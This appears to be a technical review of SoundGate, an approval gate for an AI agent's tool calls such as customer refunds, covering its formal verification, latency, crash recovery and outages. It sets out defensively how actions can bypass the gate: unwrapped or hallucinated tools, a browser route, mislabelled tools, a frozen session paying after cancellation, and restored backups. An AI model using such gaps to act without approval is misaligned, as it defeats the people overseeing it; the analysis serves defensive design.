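At 10:00 the $500 refund reaches the fourth check, and SoundGate holds it. When the manager approves it at 14:00, SoundGate confirms that nobody has cancelled the run, then releases the refund. If a restarted session submits the same refund at 14:05, it fails the second check. If the manager had clicked "reject", every later attempt would fail the third check.

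The duplicate check comes before the approval check because otherwise the request at 14:05 would go back to the manager, who might approve a second payment. The cancellation check comes first so that a cancelled run can't proceed on an earlier approval. This also blocks requests from a worker thread that the framework couldn't stop, because they arrive under the cancelled run's name.

Some actions take effect in stages. A card payment may begin with an authorisation, which sets the money aside, and end with a capture, which collects it. SoundGate treats each stage as a separate action. If the manager approves the authorisation and rejects the capture, the money stays set aside until the shop releases it.

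### Actions that bypass the gate

SoundGate's guarantees depend on complete mediation, which means that every effect it is meant to govern passes through the check. If a developer adds a second refund tool and forgets the wrapper, SoundGate never receives that tool's requests, and refunds go out without approval even though the gate works correctly.

The wrapper takes only 22 lines of Python or 42 of JavaScript. Khan considers finding every tool that needs it the real work. Khan's checking program flags direct calls to known tools, but misses calls whose target the software chooses while running and calls inside other companies' libraries. Models can also call tools that don't exist, as Llama 3.3 did in 117 of 1,000 runs. If a framework sends unknown names to a general-purpose handler, that handler needs the wrapper too.

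*Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a gate built into an operating system, shows how easily a claim of full coverage can be wrong. Its first version reported 123 paths from agents to the system, all of them mediated. A later count found 59 paths, 43 of them mediated, and the current version withdraws the original claim.

An agent that can operate a web browser can also issue the refund on the payment provider's website instead of through the wrapped tool. A check in the receiving service covers both routes. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a design in which one idempotency key covers a request whichever interface the agent uses, so switching interfaces can't produce a second payment.

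*Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor placed where an agent calls its tools covers only the actions the agent declares. A shop can use network and operating-system restrictions to ensure that each tool's process can act on the outside world only through the gate. Then, if someone forgets to wrap a tool, the result is a visible error instead of an unapproved refund.

### What Khan verified

Khan checked SoundGate's decision logic in several ways. Some of them examined a model, a simplified mathematical description of the gate, and others ran the deployed code:

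| Method | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Every order of events in small cases of the model | No violation in 74,805,201 states in the largest case |
| Machine-checked proof | The model's decisions, one request at a time | All 11 items proved |
| Machine-checked proof | The model with any number of runs and keys | All 68 proof steps checked |
| Comparison | The same 12 million random operations on the model and the deployed code | No difference |
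| Search of thread orderings | The deployed code with two competing threads | No failure in three tests |

Khan also compared the model and the code in all 729 situations that two runs with two keys can reach, trying 20 operations in each, and found no difference. Khan then deliberately broke the code in five ways to check that the tests could detect a faulty gate. The comparison caught four of the faults. The search of thread orderings caught the fifth, which appears only when a decision and a cancellation arrive at nearly the same time.

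The work uncovered two real bugs, both since fixed:

- If the agent resubmitted a held refund marked as not needing approval, SoundGate released it but left the original hold in place. The customer could then get $500 without approval and another $500 when the manager approved. Random testing found this bug.
- If the manager rejected a refund after SoundGate had released it, the records showed it as both released and rejected. Model checking found this one, and one of the proofs failed at the same point.

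Elsewhere in the paper, Khan credits the verification with finding two different bugs, one involving keys reused between runs and one in the removal of old records. The total number of bugs found is therefore unclear, but they show that even a gate with five checks is easy to get wrong.

### A verified model in a real deployment

The proofs apply to the model, and the comparison is good evidence that the code behaves the same way. The code and the model matched on twelve million operations, so the chance of a difference is below about one in four million per operation, with 95% confidence, but only for operations like those in the test. Khan accepts that this is testing rather than proof.

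Proving the code itself correct takes a lot of work. *S-Bus* (2026) reports that IronFleet, which did this for distributed systems, needed more than ten person-years of proof work. The developers of databases such as CockroachDB publish formal specifications but no proof that the code follows them.

*Agenra* (2026) narrows this gap by running the same functions whose properties its developers proved. The shop must still trust the code that carries requests to those functions, the tools and their descriptions, and the reviewers. Agenra can check that an approval exists and use it up, but it cannot check whether the reviewer was right.

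Experience with a verified compiler suggests that the remaining faults will be in the specifications and in the parts that aren't verified. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports that CompCert has had far fewer bugs than ordinary compilers, and that the bugs people did find were in those two places. The ones in unverified parts were mostly in the last stage, which prints the finished instructions.

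An approval system also depends on correct tool labels. Xu and colleagues tested CapLease, their ledger of authorisations, on 9,584 security cases. No unsafe action went through when the labels were correct, but 9,302 did when they wrongly marked tools with side effects as read-only. The same mistake would defeat SoundGate. If a shop labelled its refund tool as a lookup, SoundGate would never request the manager's approval for a refund, however good its proofs were.

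### Time per action

To measure the delay, Khan ran GPT-4o on 20 customer-service episodes from τ-bench with the gate and 20 without it, approving every write immediately. SoundGate released all 20 writes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each, in episodes that lasted 30 to 40 seconds. The task score differed in eight of the 20 pairs, and in three of those the agent did better with the gate. Khan attributes this to random variation, which is plausible since the gate refused no writes, but 20 pairs are too few to rule out a small effect.

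SoundGate can also save each decision to disk before it replies, so that a crash can't erase it. In this mode, it handled about 12,000 requests a second from 128 simultaneous clients by saving decisions in batches, and a typical request took about 7 milliseconds. With a single client, a typical request took nearly 10 milliseconds, and the gate handled 124 a second. The 1-millisecond delay and the 12,000 requests a second come from different set-ups, so a team shouldn't expect both at once. A team that needs its decisions to survive a crash should allow roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds per action on similar hardware.

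CapLease's ledger took 0.92 milliseconds on average and handled 4,650 operations a second with eight workers. That delay doesn't matter after a four-hour wait for a manager. For most teams, finding all the tools and keeping another critical service running will be a bigger burden than the added time.

### Between release and payment

A gate in front of the tool can't control an action after releasing it. Suppose the manager has approved the refund:

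| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:01:00 | SoundGate releases the refund |
| 14:01:01 | The session freezes before it sends the payment request |
| 14:01:05 | The manager cancels the run, and her screen reports that it has stopped |
| 14:01:20 | The session recovers and sends the request, and the customer gets $500 |

SoundGate followed its rules throughout, yet an effect happened after a reported stop, which Khan's fourth condition forbids. For cancelled runs, the gate guarantees only that it won't release new actions. Khan acknowledges that it can't recall an action it has already released.

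*AID-Guard* (2026) describes an authorisation system that avoids this gap when the provider's change and the approval share one transaction. Otherwise, the system rechecks the approval when it records the request as submitted, and a later withdrawal doesn't cancel that request.

In Santos-Grueiro's scripted LangChain cases, a check before the tool blocked six unauthorised attempts. A second check, in the ticket service, blocked three more that had passed the first, including one where the approver withdrew between the two checks. Peng and Wu's MasuGate likewise ties the check of a spending rule to the write it governs.

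If the payment provider offers no such check, the shop can still shorten the gap by asking for the release immediately before sending the payment request. It can also have the gate send the payment request, so that the session isn't involved in the last step, but the network may still delay the request.

### Lost and restored records

If the system crashes after the gate releases the refund, the shop may not know whether the customer has the money. *KedgeFlow* (2026), which describes a control system for company agents, identifies five points at which a crash leaves the permission used up but no result saved. These points come from reading the code, not from crash tests.

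*Matoi* (2026) proposes marking such a step as "unknown" after a restart. The system cancels only steps that hadn't started and returns only their share of the budget. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* similarly requires the caller to look up the original request instead of submitting a new one.

SoundGate's decisions survive an ordinary crash because the gate rebuilds its records from its own log before it accepts any requests. When Khan killed and restarted the gate, it still refused repeats and requests from cancelled runs. If the crash cut off the last entry in the log, the gate can safely skip that entry because it had not yet replied to that request. If an earlier entry is damaged, the gate refuses to start until an operator repairs the log. SoundGate doesn't save pending holds, so after a restart the agent must resubmit a waiting refund before the manager can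 approve it.

An old but undamaged log is more dangerous. Suppose the gate releases the refund at 14:01, its disk fails at 15:00, and an operator restores a backup from 13:00. The restored gate has no record of the release. If the agent submits the refund again, the manager gets a new request and may approve it a second time. A resubmitted action that needs no approval would go ahead at once, and a run the manager cancelled at 14:30 would be active again.

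*Matoi* warns that its guarantee breaks if someone restores an older backup or runs two copies of the journal independently, and it has no outside service to detect either. Xu and colleagues also assume that nobody rolls back their ledger. The proofs are still correct in these cases, but their assumptions no longer hold. The provider's idempotency key would stop the duplicate payment if the provider still has it on record. It wouldn't restore the cancellation, so the operator should compare the restored log with other records before letting the gate release anything.

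### When the gate is unavailable

If a tool can't reach the gate, the wrapper must refuse the action, because otherwise anyone who disabled the gate would also remove the approval requirement. Khan tested this by never starting the gate and by killing it during a session, and no action went through in either case. Refusing the action protects the shop's money but makes the gate a single point of failure, since an outage stops every refund, including those the manager has approved.

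Running several copies reduces the risk. Khan ran three copies of SoundGate that had to agree on each decision, then killed the one in charge. Another took over within 1.9 seconds and refused to release a refund that the first had already released. All three ran on one computer, so the test doesn't cover the failure of a data centre. When Khan simulated a 10-millisecond round trip between machines, a typical request took 21.5 milliseconds. The proofs don't cover the software that keeps the copies in agreement.

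A shop can also divide its runs among independent gates, because SoundGate never needs one run's records to decide about another. If one gate fails, only its own runs stop. In case a manager is absent, a separate program can reject held actions after a deadline. In Khan's test, a later approval didn't revive an action that had expired this way. If the deadline program fails, the action stays on hold.

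Putting the check in the payment service removes the extra program only if that service also stores the approvals. If the approvals are stored elsewhere, the payment service must block any refunds it can't confirm are authorised, so an outage of the approval service eventually stops refunds too. A permit issued beforehand lets a refund go through during a short outage, but it also lets the refund go through after the approval has been withdrawn.
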